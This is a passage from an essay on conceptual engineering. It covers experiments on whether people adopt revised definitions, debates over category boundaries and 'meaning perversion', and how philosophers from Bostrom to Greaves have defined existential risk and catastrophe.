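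We can learn little from three famous cases about how often such attempts succeed, because failed proposals are easy to forget. Experiments can help, since researchers can choose a definition in advance and see whether people adopt it, but researchers have run few so far.

### Can people reason with a new meaning?

Someone may accept a new definition and still be unable to use it consistently. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2020) calls the ability to use a new definition consistently "conceptual control". He reviews earlier experiments on how readers understand words with several related senses, and argues that this control has gaps.

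Several of the experiments concern "see", which usually refers to vision but can also mean "know" or "understand". Participants read sentences like these:

- Joe sees the problems that lie ahead.
- Jack sees the problems he left behind.

Readers slowed down and their pupils widened at phrases like "he left behind", even though neither sentence is about eyesight and it shouldn't matter where the problems are. This suggests that they had automatically assumed that whatever Jack sees is in front of him. The assumption also seemed to affect how plausible other participants found the sentences. When the researchers used "knows" instead of "sees", participants found it more plausible that someone knows about his past problems than about his future ones, but the preference reversed with "sees". Familiarity may account for part of this result, since "problems that lie ahead" is a stock phrase.

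Fischer thinks such mistakes occur when one sense of a word is much more common than the others and the new sense keeps only some of the ideas associated with the common one. Announcing that a word has a special sense does not prevent them. He finds the same mistake in an argument by the philosopher A. J. Ayer about Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger. Ayer explained that he would say Macbeth "saw" a dagger only to describe what the experience was like, without implying that anything was there. He then concluded that Macbeth must have seen *something*, and since it wasn't a physical dagger, it had to be a mental object. That conclusion relies on the ordinary sense of "see", which Ayer had just set aside.

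Fischer considers Haslanger's "woman" a safer revision. He describes her new sense as "systemically oppressed female adult", which only adds information to the ordinary idea of a woman, and readers are generally good at adding information. But Haslanger's actual definition leaves out the ship's carpenter of 1890 and can include a male who passes as female. To follow it in such cases, readers must suppress the idea that women are female, which is probably the word's strongest association. By Fischer's reasoning, they are likely to find that difficult.

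The difficulty may shrink as a new sense becomes common. Words ending in "-phobic" once referred mainly to medical conditions such as claustrophobia, but campaigners made "homophobic" and "xenophobic" more common than the medical terms. Fischer reports early findings that "homophobic" still makes readers briefly think of a mental illness, but that this no longer influences their conclusions.

### An experiment with Pluto and dinosaurs

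In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) tested whether a short text can change how people use a concept. They chose two revisions that scientists already accept: Pluto is not a planet, and dinosaurs are not extinct, because birds are dinosaurs.

The researchers recruited 1,091 people in Britain and the United States through an online survey platform. Of these, 730 read about either the Pluto revision or the dinosaur revision, in a text of about 200 words or a longer one with pictures. Between two hours and three days later, the researchers invited these readers to a second survey that looked unrelated. To discourage people from giving the answer they thought was wanted, the researchers sent it from a different account and mixed the key question with others on topics such as trees and Taylor Swift. The final analysis compared the 548 readers who took the second survey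 with 361 people who had read none of the texts.

Each person did one of three tasks. Some completed a sentence such as "Pluto is ...". Some listed three characteristics that came to mind when they thought of Pluto or of dinosaurs. The rest picked the planets from four items that included Pluto, or the dinosaurs from four items that included a seagull.

The texts had a large effect on the sorting task for both concepts. In the other two tasks, the share of people who called Pluto a planet was about 20 percentage points lower among readers than non-readers. But people who had read that birds are dinosaurs were about as likely as anyone else to write that dinosaurs are extinct. The longer text about Pluto produced clear changes in all three tasks, while the short one did so only in sorting. This is only weak evidence that pictures help, because the researchers found no significant difference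 when they compared the two texts directly.

Perhaps the readers learned a new fact but kept their old concept. Landes and Reuter give the example of France, whose longest border is with Brazil because of French Guiana. People can know this and still think only of Paris and the French flag when they hear the country's name. The researchers adopt a psychological view in which a concept consists of what comes to mind automatically. The sorting task may therefore have measured knowledge, while the open-ended tasks came closer to measuring concepts. A campaigner who wants a new definition to change how people see the world needs to change their concepts, which was harder than changing their knowledge.

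The researchers surveyed another 180 people in 2024 to find out why Pluto was easier. Participants thought Pluto was much more like a typical planet than an eagle was like a typical dinosaur. They were also more familiar with the scientific view of Pluto than with that of eagles. Eighteen years after the vote in Prague, 49 per cent agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, 31 per cent disagreed, and the rest didn't know. Only 16 per cent agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. So the text about Pluto may have worked partly because readers had already come across the scientific view in newspapers and at school.

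A delay of at most three days is too short to show whether people will use a new concept for years. Planets and dinosaurs also have little in common with politically contested categories. Nobody's legal rights depend on whether Pluto is a planet, and readers were probably willing to trust NASA about it. Landes and Reuter cite Haslanger's definition of "woman" as a revision that philosophers have proposed but made very little effort to spread.

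The experiment also could not show that either revision was justified, since a persuasive text in favour of restoring Pluto might have worked just as well. The researchers thought it would be unethical to use their authority to spread concepts that did not serve their participants' interests, so they chose cases in which astronomers and palaeontologists had already argued for the revisions. Someone who tested a political definition in this way would still have to justify it separately, however many readers adopted it.

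Words with less definite uses may be even harder to change. In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, Haket and Daniels (2024) used a language model to compare the contexts in which 24 words occurred in 1,251 recorded British conversations. The contexts of "duty" varied most, and they concluded that improving words one by one may be impractical on a large scale. But their method measures differences in context, and a word can keep the same meaning in different contexts, as "dog" does at the vet's and in the park.

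### "Climate emergency"

Campaigners can also keep a concept the same but give it a more forceful name. In 2019 the *Guardian* announced it would use "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" in place of "climate change". Its editor, Katharine Viner, said the old phrase "sounds rather passive and gentle" for what scientists regard as a catastrophe.

*Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke, Sinatra and a fourth colleague, 2024) reports a survey testing how 5,137 Americans, drawn at random from a national panel, responded to such terms. According to the environmental news site Grist, each person answered questions containing one of five phrases: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". The questions covered people's familiarity with the phrase, their concern about the problem, how urgent they thought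 it was, their support for climate policies and their willingness to eat less red meat.

According to USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”*, people found "climate change" and "global warming" more familiar, concerning and urgent than the three newer terms. "Climate justice" came last, and only 33 per cent recognised it. Support for policies and willingness to eat less meat were roughly the same whichever term people saw. Political party made a much larger difference: 91 per cent of Democrats said they were concerned about "climate change", compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

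Goldwert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes their view that attention to subtle differences in wording "is not an effective use of resources".

These results give reason to doubt that a stronger word will produce a stronger response. But people who didn't recognise a term were generally less likely to express concern about it, and terms become familiar through use. A newspaper that prints "climate emergency" every day for ten years might therefore raise concern in a way that one questionnaire cannot detect. "Climate justice" is also a poor test of wording alone, because it refers to the fair sharing of harms and costs, and someone could worry a great deal about rising temperatures but much less about how those are shared.

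Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) argues that the choice of term matters even if it doesn't inspire people to act. Viner's remark suggests one reason, which is that a term can understate the facts, as she thought "climate change" did. Whether she was right depends on how dangerous the warming is and on what we mean by an emergency, and surveys of readers' reactions can't settle either question.

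## When definitions made for a purpose mislead or are abused

People who see "climate emergency" in a headline will probably assume that there is little time left and that someone should act at once. An editor might have a private definition of "emergency" that makes the headline true even if both assumptions are wrong, but her readers would still form false beliefs. Anyone who defends a definition by its aims has to deal with this problem, and with the fact that people with bad aims can use the same method.

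### An argument about whales

Writers on LessWrong, a website about how to reason well, have argued for years about whether a definition can be wrong. In a series of posts in 2008, the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, attacked the idea that we may define a word any way we like. He argued that when we put something in a category, we infer things about it that we haven't observed. If someone tells you there is a bird in a box, you expect feathers. A good category groups things that are alike in many ways, so these guesses are usually right. His example of a bad category was "wiggin", a word he invented for people with black hair and green eyes. If these people have nothing else in common, and people with green eyes are no more likely than others to have black hair, the word doesn't help us guess anything.

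The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended more freedom in defining categories in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He imagined someone telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon has one ministry for *dag*, the creatures people hunt from boats, and another for *behemah*, land animals. He gives whales to the first ministry because its staff live on the coast and know about ships. Solomon could learn everything about a whale's lungs and ancestry without finding a mistake in this arrangement.

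Alexander compared categories to national borders, which people draw by weighing several considerations. Turkey, for example, owned a small plot of land inside Syria because it held the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman sultans. Alexander argued that if we can make an exception to a border for a dead man, we can make one to the categories "man" and "woman" when it would greatly help a living person.

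In *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, an online exchange about these ideas, one contributor objected that categories made for human convenience don't lead to knowledge. Traditional Indian astronomers counted nine "planets": the Sun, the Moon, the five planets visible to the naked eye, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. The list was useful for predicting eclipses but a poor starting point for explaining why planets move as they do. The reply was that a category can be better for one purpose and worse for another, as Solomon's ministries show.

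Zack Davis, who has written several responses to Alexander, agrees that more than one way of grouping animals can be right. A sailor who groups dolphins with sharks will make good guesses about how they swim, because both have fins and streamlined bodies, but he will be wrong if he expects dolphins to lay eggs, as about 97 per cent of fish species do. Davis thinks our values may determine which features we want to predict, but not which groupings let us predict them. Similarly, a mapmaker can leave mountains off a political map, but a map of mountains would be inaccurate if she left off Everest because her sister died climbing it.

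Someone might reply that he calls dolphins fish and still predicts their behaviour as well as anyone. Davis answers that this person must be privately keeping track of the difference between dolphins and fish, while his listeners hear only the word "fish".

### Grand titles and low pay

Davis uses job titles to illustrate the harm to listeners. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. A job seeker can then infer the pay from the title. Now suppose employers, meaning to be kind, give grand titles to half of the low-paid workers. A grand title used to guarantee high pay, but now only half the jobs with grand titles pay well.

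Information theory provides a way to measure the loss. The job seeker's uncertainty about pay is about 0.92 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. At first, learning the title removes all of that uncertainty. After the change, the amount it removes is

I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title) ≈ 0.92 + 0.92 − 1.58 ≈ 0.25 bits,

where H stands for uncertainty. The title is now only about a quarter as informative as it was.

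However, a title can become informative if institutions act on it. If a new law gave a pension to everyone with a grand title, job seekers could again learn something important from the title. "Married" works partly in this way, because a registrar who declares a couple married gives them legal rights without predicting anything about them. Davis's objection is therefore strongest against redefinitions that change only the label, and weaker against those that institutions act on.

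The title of Davis's later essay, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), would go too far as a claim about every category with untidy boundaries. People may also choose such boundaries because some mistakes do much more harm than others.

### A label for hazards

Suppose a panel must decide which of 100 hazards to label "global", and 20 of the hazards need a global response. A narrow label would apply to 20 hazards, 18 of which need that response. A broad label would apply to the same 20 and to 30 more, including the other two that need a global response.

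| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards with the label | 20 | 50 |
| Labelled hazards that need the response | 18 | 20 |
| Share of labelled hazards that need it | 90% | 40% |
| False alarms | 2 | 30 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 0 |

Suppose also that governments act on every labelled hazard and on no others. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does c units, the total harm is 2 + 2c under the narrow label and 30 under the broad one. The broad label is better only if c is greater than 14, because it adds 28 false alarms and catches two more real cases, or 14 false alarms for each.

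If a missed case could kill millions of people and a false alarm wastes a year of committee work, c may be far above 14. The panel then has a strong reason to choose the broad label, even though most of the hazards it covers don't need a global response. An aim can therefore justify a boundary without anyone on the panel believing anything false.

Suppose a minister learned the term "global hazard" when the panel used the narrow label. When she hears that a hazard is global, she assumes a 90 per cent chance that it needs the response, but under the broad label the chance is 40 per cent. She also thinks a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad (c = 1). By that weighting, errors total 4 under the narrow label and 30 under the broad one, and she should act only when the chance is above a half. Because nobody told her that the label had changed, she acts on hazards she would otherwise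 have left alone, following the panel's judgement of how bad each error is instead of her own.

The panel could have avoided this by telling her. It could also have used two labels, such as "global" for the first 20 hazards and "possibly global" for the other 30, only about 7 per cent of which need the response. Each government could then decide how cautious to be. But a treaty may have to attach a duty to a single list. The panel would then have to choose where the list ends, and people who disagreed about c would disagree about the definition.

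The calculation also depends on everyone agreeing which 20 hazards need a global response. If the panel could also redefine "needs a global response", nobody could show that its label was a bad one.

Davis's argument is compatible with Haslanger's category, since he allows our aims to determine what we try to explain. But it counts against her reason for keeping the word "woman", which is the word's effect on people who apply it to themselves, because that effect has nothing to do with better predictions. Listeners who know only the ordinary sense of the word could be misled, as the minister was, unless the speaker explains the change.

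### Meaning perversion

The hazard panel wanted to prevent disasters. Marques (2020), in *Amelioration vs Perversion*, is concerned instead with people who revise meanings to keep themselves in power, and people who do terrible things while sincerely believing they are building a better world. Haslanger said that whether a new analysis is an improvement depends on the purposes of the inquiry, but Marques thinks it would be naive to conclude that good purposes are enough.

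Some of her examples come from Nazi Germany. Victor Klemperer, a scholar who kept a diary there, recorded how "fanatical" turned from a criticism into a compliment, until it seemed that nobody could be a hero without being a fanatic. After the war he met young people who were sincerely trying to unlearn Nazi ideas but fell back into them whenever heroism came up.

Marques also quotes the journalist Masha Gessen on Soviet elections. Voting was compulsory, and citizens received a ballot with one name for each office, which they put in the box in full view of others. Officials called this the "free expression of citizen will". Gessen argues that the phrase drained the meaning from words like "free" and "election" and left people with no words for what they had experienced.

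Marques gives two definitions of what she calls meaning perversion. The causal definition describes it as an attempt to take over language in a way that makes people worse off. This is hard to apply in advance because nobody can foresee all the effects of a new definition. Under what she calls the constitutive definition, speakers pervert a word's meaning if they present themselves as upholding a value the word carries but erode that value by applying the word to something unsuitable.

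The phrase "free election" describes a procedure and expresses approval of it, because it lets citizens choose who governs them. Soviet officials applied the phrase to elections that offered no choice, to claim the same approval for them. As in Stevenson's persuasive definitions, they changed what the phrase described but kept the approval it conveyed.

Marques explains why such uses are hard to resist by comparing them with code words. An American politician who says "inner city" to make listeners think of Black people can deny that he was talking about race. A ruler who has perverted the meaning of "free elections" doesn't need to deny anything, because he can ask his critics how they could be against free elections. Since they aren't, they struggle to answer.

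The constitutive definition works well when speakers fall short of a value they profess. Soviet officials said that elections expressed the will of the people, but a ballot with one name on it can't do that, whatever one thinks of communism. The definition helps less when people disagree about which value a word carries. In 1990, someone who thought marriage was for having children might have said that calling two men married perverted the word, while someone who thought it was for commitment and mutual care would have seen nothing wrong. Both could have used Marques's definition, and it wouldn't have helped them agree.

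Marques is doubtful about redefining "race". Philip Kitcher would let biologists use the word for groups with shared ancestry if the research were valuable enough to outweigh the damage the word does elsewhere. Marques finds this cavalier, since biologists can use the technical term "clade" instead. She compares "race" with "witch". Historians can study the women accused of witchcraft without redefining "witch" to refer to them.

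Haslanger compares races with monarchs. Marques replies in a note that, for all we know, treating races as real social groups could hinder progress toward a fairer society. Neither has evidence about what happens when people adopt a social definition of race, so their disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof.

Marques concludes that a permissible revision must have no harmful consequences and must not misapply a word. Taken literally, the first requirement would forbid the brain criterion for death because it has distressed some families, however many lives transplants have saved. Her more reasonable practical advice is that people who revise meanings should expect bad side effects, try to foresee them, and be ready to change course.

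### Podosky's four conditions

Podosky, in *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?*, examines what would have to be possible for new definitions to do the good that reformers hope for. He sets out four conditions:

1. Reformers can deliberately get a large community to adopt their proposal.
2. The proposal can change existing social categories, and not only how people describe them.
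3. People can adopt the proposal for the right reasons, at least where those reasons are part of the project.
4. Reformers can do all this without a high risk of harm.

The second condition concerns what philosophers call looping effects. How we classify people affects how we treat them, which can change the group and then how we classify its members. The third condition matters for reforms like same-sex marriage. If people called two women married only because a newspaper's style guide required it, they might go on treating the couple as badly as before.

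To illustrate the fourth, Podosky imagines a campaign to stop people counting animals as "food". Even if it succeeded, it might push farmers into poverty. He calls it "degeneration" when a revision works as planned but does harm. Meaning perversion can happen whether or not anybody succeeds in changing a meaning.

Podosky uses these conditions to compare three theories of what conceptual engineers are trying to change. On Cappelen's theory, they are trying to change what words refer to, which Cappelen thinks people can hardly control. Podosky concludes that, if Cappelen is right, reformers risk unintended harm without knowing their chances of success.

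According to Sarah Sawyer, conceptual engineers try to bring the use of a word into line with a subject matter that stays fixed. Podosky objects that people have argued about the nature of race for hundreds of years, so conceptual engineers often couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. Sawyer's theory also rules out looping effects, in which defining a group changes the group, because that would change the subject.

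Podosky thinks a third theory comes closest to meeting his conditions, though he does not argue that it is true. On this theory, which he attributes to Haslanger, Thomasson and Nado, conceptual engineers try to change how people use words and concepts, guided by the functions those practices serve.

Podosky takes the goals of social justice for granted, so his conditions mostly concern whether a redefinition *can* work. A dictatorship that runs the schools and newspapers would meet the first two more easily than any philosopher could. It might meet the third if its leaders were sincere and their followers came to share their reasons. The fourth would count against it only on an account of harm that its leaders might reject.

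Podosky mentions an argument by Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber that our lack of control over concepts may be a good thing. If a society built institutions to spread better concepts, the wrong people might take them over. Such institutions could also limit freedom of thought even if the right people ran them.

### Who may revise a shared concept?

Queloz has also written about this question, the authority problem. According to van de Poel, the problem is less serious for concepts that professionals design for their own work, partly because their expertise gives them some authority. Nobody has similar authority over "freedom" or "woman". Van de Poel thinks it would be undesirable, and in the end authoritarian, for even an elected government to redesign such general concepts.

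His example is a dispute between the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin wanted to define liberty so as to reduce its conflicts with justice. Suppose a just law requires a landowner to let walkers cross his fields. If liberty is only the freedom to do what justice allows, the landowner hasn't lost any. Williams objected that such a definition suppresses a real political disagreement. The landowner may be wrong to oppose the law, but he ought to be able to say what freedom he has lost. A definition can therefore put an opponent at a disadvantage without deceiving anyone.

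Experts also have less authority when other people start to rely on their definitions. Members of the hazard panel may know better than anyone which hazards need a global response, but they have no special knowledge of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and other people will suffer the consequences of both. A similar worry motivates recent calls to democratise research on existential risk.

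Van de Poel thinks Haslanger's project would be bound to fail if it aimed to redesign "woman" for everybody. He finds it more plausible as a social and political intervention that shocks people into noticing injustice and might indirectly change the general concept. Read this way, the project raises a less serious problem of authority, because Haslanger is not deciding what the word will mean for others but making a proposal they can reject.

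### Different concepts for different aims

If nobody is entitled to choose one concept for everyone, people could use several. Brigandt and Rosario, in *Strategic Conceptual Engineering for Epistemic and Social Aims*, point out that biologists already do this. The classical concept of a gene helped them to predict how traits pass from one generation to the next. The molecular concept helps them to explain how a gene leads a cell to make a particular molecule. Different purposes call for different concepts, and Brigandt and Rosario think the same is true of gender. They propose at least three concepts:

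- To identify and explain discrimination, we need a concept that compares how a society treats different genders. It doesn't have to settle exactly who is a woman, or imply that every woman is worse off.
- To assign legal rights and social recognition, we should count as a woman anyone who sincerely identifies as one.
- To help people gain confidence and power, we need concepts that include psychological and social resources on which they can draw. These may differ from one group of women to another.

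The first concept avoids Haslanger's difficulty with females who aren't oppressed. The second drops Jenkins's requirement that a woman take certain social norms to apply to her. Brigandt and Rosario call this an ideological test and point out that a recent immigrant might fail it because she doesn't yet know the local norms. They compare being a woman with being a registered Republican in the United States, who can vote in the party's primaries without holding typical Republican views.

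The comparison isn't perfect. A party has an official register, so it is clear what a person joins by signing it. Someone who identifies as a woman must have some idea of the group she identifies with. Brigandt and Rosario reply that she need only identify with the group people commonly call "women". But the dispute began because people disagree about who belongs to that group.

Using several concepts, like giving the hazard panel two labels, means that people with different purposes don't have to fight over one boundary. For example, a sociologist can study discrimination with a concept that would be useless for deciding who may stay in a women's refuge.

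Brigandt and Rosario admit that public discussion may still need one main meaning for a word. For "gender" and "woman", they would choose the meaning based on self-identification, because they think rights and recognition are the most urgent political issue now. They say that people must show an aim is legitimate even when everyone accepts it, and they acknowledge that some feminists oppose their own aim. Their approach settles some disputes about definitions, but not the hardest ones, in which each side wants the same word for public use.

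### Telling a proposal from propaganda

Haslanger said that taking over a word is acceptable only if the goals are acceptable. People who don't share her goals may wonder whether anything else distinguishes her proposal from propaganda. They can apply some tests for this without agreeing with her about gender.

People who redefine a term could consider, for example, whether the redefinition would still have its intended effect if listeners knew about it. The hazard panel's new label would have failed this test, since the minister acted only because she hadn't heard of the change. Haslanger explained her definition and her reasons for it, and hoped that readers would think about both. But openness isn't sufficient, since Soviet votes were called elections even though voters could see that there was only one name on the ballot.

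They couldn't safely say that the election wasn't free. A second test is therefore whether opponents can still state their case. Haslanger passes it easily. She leaves people the word "female", allows for other definitions of "woman", and offers to use different terms if someone else insists on "woman". A critic can use her vocabulary to disagree with her, by denying that most females are women.

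A conservative who thinks Haslanger is wrong about gender can agree that her proposal passes both tests. The tests aren't completely neutral, since they assume that people shouldn't deceive or silence one another, which a committed Stalinist might reject. Still, people with very different political views accept this assumption, including many who reject Haslanger's feminism.

Passing the tests doesn't make a proposal good. A segregationist in the 1920s could have explained openly why he wanted the "one drop" rule and let his critics publish their replies. To show what was wrong with his definition, they would have had to argue that its purpose was unjust, which no test of honesty could have shown. They could also have questioned Virginia's authority to impose such a definition. The state wrote a version of the rule into law in 1924, when it kept most of its Black citizens from voting, so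 most of the people with the most to lose from the definition had no say in it.

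## How existential risk was defined, 2002 to 2024

Most of the people whom a bad definition of existential risk could harm do not exist yet, so they have no say in it. The philosophers who defined the term tried to take them into account. These philosophers use "existential catastrophe" for an event that ends humanity or does something comparably bad to its future, and "existential risk" for the chance of such an event. An asteroid that kills everyone is a clear case, but since 2002 they have disagreed about what else is comparably bad.

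### The empty box

In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A person can recover from a car theft, a country can recover from a recession, and humanity can cope with thinning of the ozone layer. A fatal car crash and a genocide also affect only part of humanity, but their victims cannot recover. Existential risks are those that threaten all of humanity and from which it could never recover.

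Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought a Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years would be extremely horrible, but it would not count as an existential risk because humanity could eventually recover.

In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note announcing an early draft, Bostrom said he wanted "a better view of the threat picture". His reasons for treating existential risks as a separate category were mostly practical. People learned to manage fires and epidemics by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that ends humanity. Protection against such risks also benefits every country, whichever one pays for it, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Hardly anyone was studying the subject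 either, and he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly.

Many of these reasons apply equally to disasters that people survive but can never reverse, which helps to explain why Bostrom did not stop at extinction. He described four kinds of existential disaster:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings whose technology has given them much greater abilities and longer lives.
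- In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because a single mind has taken over the world.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

Three of the four descriptions mention posthumanity. Bostrom concluded from this that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, "because of the way we have defined existential risks". He therefore thought we should not blame technology for imposing such risks, since without it we would have no chance of avoiding them.

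Bostrom's definition has the weakness that Antony found in making "women are subordinated" true by definition. Someone might believe that people could live well for millions of years with the tools of 1800. She could accept Bostrom's name for that future and still see no reason to fear it. To persuade her, he would need a separate argument that such a life falls terribly short of what people could have had.

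He saw that a lot depended on the meaning of "desirable", but he left open whether a desirable future has to include most people alive today. If it does, he noted, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would count as a disaster, because it would come too late for nearly all of those people.

In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic, irreversible loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" allows for the fact that nothing can live forever in a universe that is running out of usable energy. The word "desirable", previously part of his account of shrieks, now appeared in the main definition, so anyone applying the definition had to decide what kind of future was desirable.

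### Good and bad extinction

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, observed that people more often used "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute in Cambridge, used this definition on its website. Torres gave a problem case for each definition.

Defining an existential catastrophe as the end of our species leads to what Torres called the problem of good extinction. Over millions of years, our descendants could evolve into a new species that is wiser, healthier and kinder than we are. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, so this would be an existential catastrophe under that definition, though hardly anyone would want to prevent it. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because intelligent life would have continued and improved.

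The problem of bad extinction affects Bostrom's definition instead. Suppose engineers copy a religious extremist's mind onto a computer. The mind makes many copies of itself, which all share his beliefs and soon become far more intelligent than any human. They kill every human being, then spread through space and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and has arguably fulfilled its potential, so Bostrom's definition seems to imply that no existential catastrophe has happened.

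Torres also doubted that there were any facts about what humanity's "potential" is. Someone who wants people to return to hunting and gathering would describe that potential very differently from someone who wants them to become posthuman. Torres thought "permanent" was too strong, since it excludes a collapse that lasts a billion years and then ends.

To repair the definition, Torres tentatively proposed that an existential risk is a risk of a worldwide catastrophe that affects all later generations and either kills people or drastically and permanently lowers their quality of life. The people affected must be the present population or any future population "that we care about". We would care about the kinder species and not want the extremist's copies to replace us, so the definition handles both cases as Torres wanted. But it now depends heavily on who "we" are. Haslanger put "our" in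 quotation marks when she wrote about our purposes, and the same caution would be useful here.

### What a tyranny destroys

The same year, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, also at Oxford, considered a different sort of case in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). A dictatorship takes over the world and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. It lasts for thousands of years, until a huge volcanic eruption ruins harvests and everybody starves. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the dictatorship had done most of the damage long before the eruption. Under a definition that counts only extinction, the eruption would be the catastrophe.

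Bostrom's definition counts an oppressive global regime as an existential catastrophe if escape is impossible, but it is hard to apply if there is a slight chance of escape. Humanity should try to avoid such a regime for the same reasons that it should avoid extinction. Yet if people did escape, it would be odd to say that their potential had been permanently destroyed.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is an average of how good each possible outcome would be, with more weight on the likelier ones. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of a flourishing future worth 200 units and an even chance of one worth nothing. The expected value is

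0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100.

Suppose the dictatorship now takes over, life under it has no value on balance, and there is a 2 per cent chance of an uprising that would restore humanity's earlier prospects. The expected value falls to 0.02 × 100 = 2. The takeover has removed 98 units, and an eruption that later kills everyone would remove only the remaining 2.

On this definition the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape, because it removed 98 per cent of the expected value when it happened. The escape would raise the expected value from 2 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They suggested the origin of life as an example.

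The definition awkwardly counts the eruption as an existential catastrophe too, because it removes everything that was left, which is a large fraction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this for a similar case, in which the last hope of escape disappears. But someone deciding in advance how much to spend on preventing each event should care that one would destroy 98 units and the other 2, a difference that the label "existential catastrophe" doesn't convey.

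Cotton-Barratt and Ord used "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. Two people can therefore both accept their definition but value different things, and so disagree about nearly every event it might cover.

Ord used "potential" again in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He didn't mention extinction separately, because extinction would destroy all of that potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his explanation that the destruction can be "nearly complete", with some remote chance of recovery. The definition therefore covers a dictatorship that people might escape. Ord left the exact threshold vague and chose not to say precisely how the range of possible futures determines our potential.

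Ord also held that an existential catastrophe need not look like a catastrophe. If humanity could do far better than it does now, an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress would qualify. He compared this to parents who choose not to educate their child, who may not suffer at the time but has lost a great deal. The comparison is persuasive about children because we have seen what education does for them. Nobody has seen a humanity that fulfilled its potential, so people who disagree about how much we would lose by giving up progress have much less evidence.

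### Greaves's survey

Greaves's working paper *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) set out the available definitions and the reasons for choosing between them. It appeared in a philosophy journal in 2024.

Greaves found extinction too broad a criterion. Humanity will die out eventually, and if it lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a preventable catastrophe. The loss of our species might not be a disaster either. Our descendants might evolve into another species or move to other planets, or a different kind of intelligent, sentient being might replace us. The best definition based on extinction that she could construct was the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

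That wording makes a large difference to how we classify a takeover by Torres's extremist machines. If the machines can feel, then by Greaves's reasoning their takeover might not be an existential catastrophe, however many people they kill. Torres thought it obviously was one. Their disagreement is partly moral, because someone who judges impartially how much good the future contains may side with Greaves, while someone who thinks we owe something special to human beings will side with Torres.

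Even the improved definition was too narrow for Greaves, because it leaves out three kinds of event that worry people who study existential risk:

- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population that barely feeds itself and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation.
- An oppressive regime uses advanced technology to control the world permanently, and most people live badly from then on.
- Extreme climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

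Greaves's solution is to use extinction as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which she assumes for simplicity. She acknowledges that some people reject this assumption because they think we do no wrong to people by never bringing them into existence, give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or believe humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without us. They might still want a word for permanent worldwide tyranny, but they would need a different benchmark, which Greaves leaves to others to find.

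Greaves then asked whether to judge an event by its actual harm or its expected harm. If we judge by actual harm, nobody living under a new dictatorship can be sure that its takeover was an existential catastrophe, since it might collapse next year. Trivial acts also raise a problem. Suppose I help someone across the road, and the slight delay changes which children people conceive. A century later, a descendant of one of those children becomes a permanent dictator of the world. My help caused the loss of nearly all future value, but it seems strange to call it an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this result, since nobody could have known and staying at home might have been just as disastrous.

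She prefers expected value, and a formula shows exactly how she measures the loss. Let E be the expected value now, E(C) the expected value if an event C happened, and E(X) the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be reasonable. With the earlier numbers, the dictatorship's takeover removes 100 − 2 = 98 units and extinction would remove 100, so the takeover qualifies on either threshold.

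The comparison with extinction matters because value may exist elsewhere. Suppose that aliens on a distant planet will enjoy 1,000 units of value whatever we do. The takeover then reduces the total from 1,100 to 1,002, a loss of only about 9 per cent. But extinction would reduce it to 1,000, so the takeover destroys 98 of the 100 units that depend on humanity.

The meaning of "if C happened" is less obvious. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. Suppose its subjects still put their chance of overthrowing it at one half, so the expected value on their evidence is 50. Then a clerk publishes proof that the regime is permanent. Expected value *given the news* of this falls almost to zero, so publishing the proof looks like an existential catastrophe. But publication doesn't change the regime's prospects. Greaves would therefore ask what difference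 the event itself *would make*, an approach that philosophers call counterfactual imaging. On this approach, publication doesn't count as an existential catastrophe.

### Is potential anything more than expected value?

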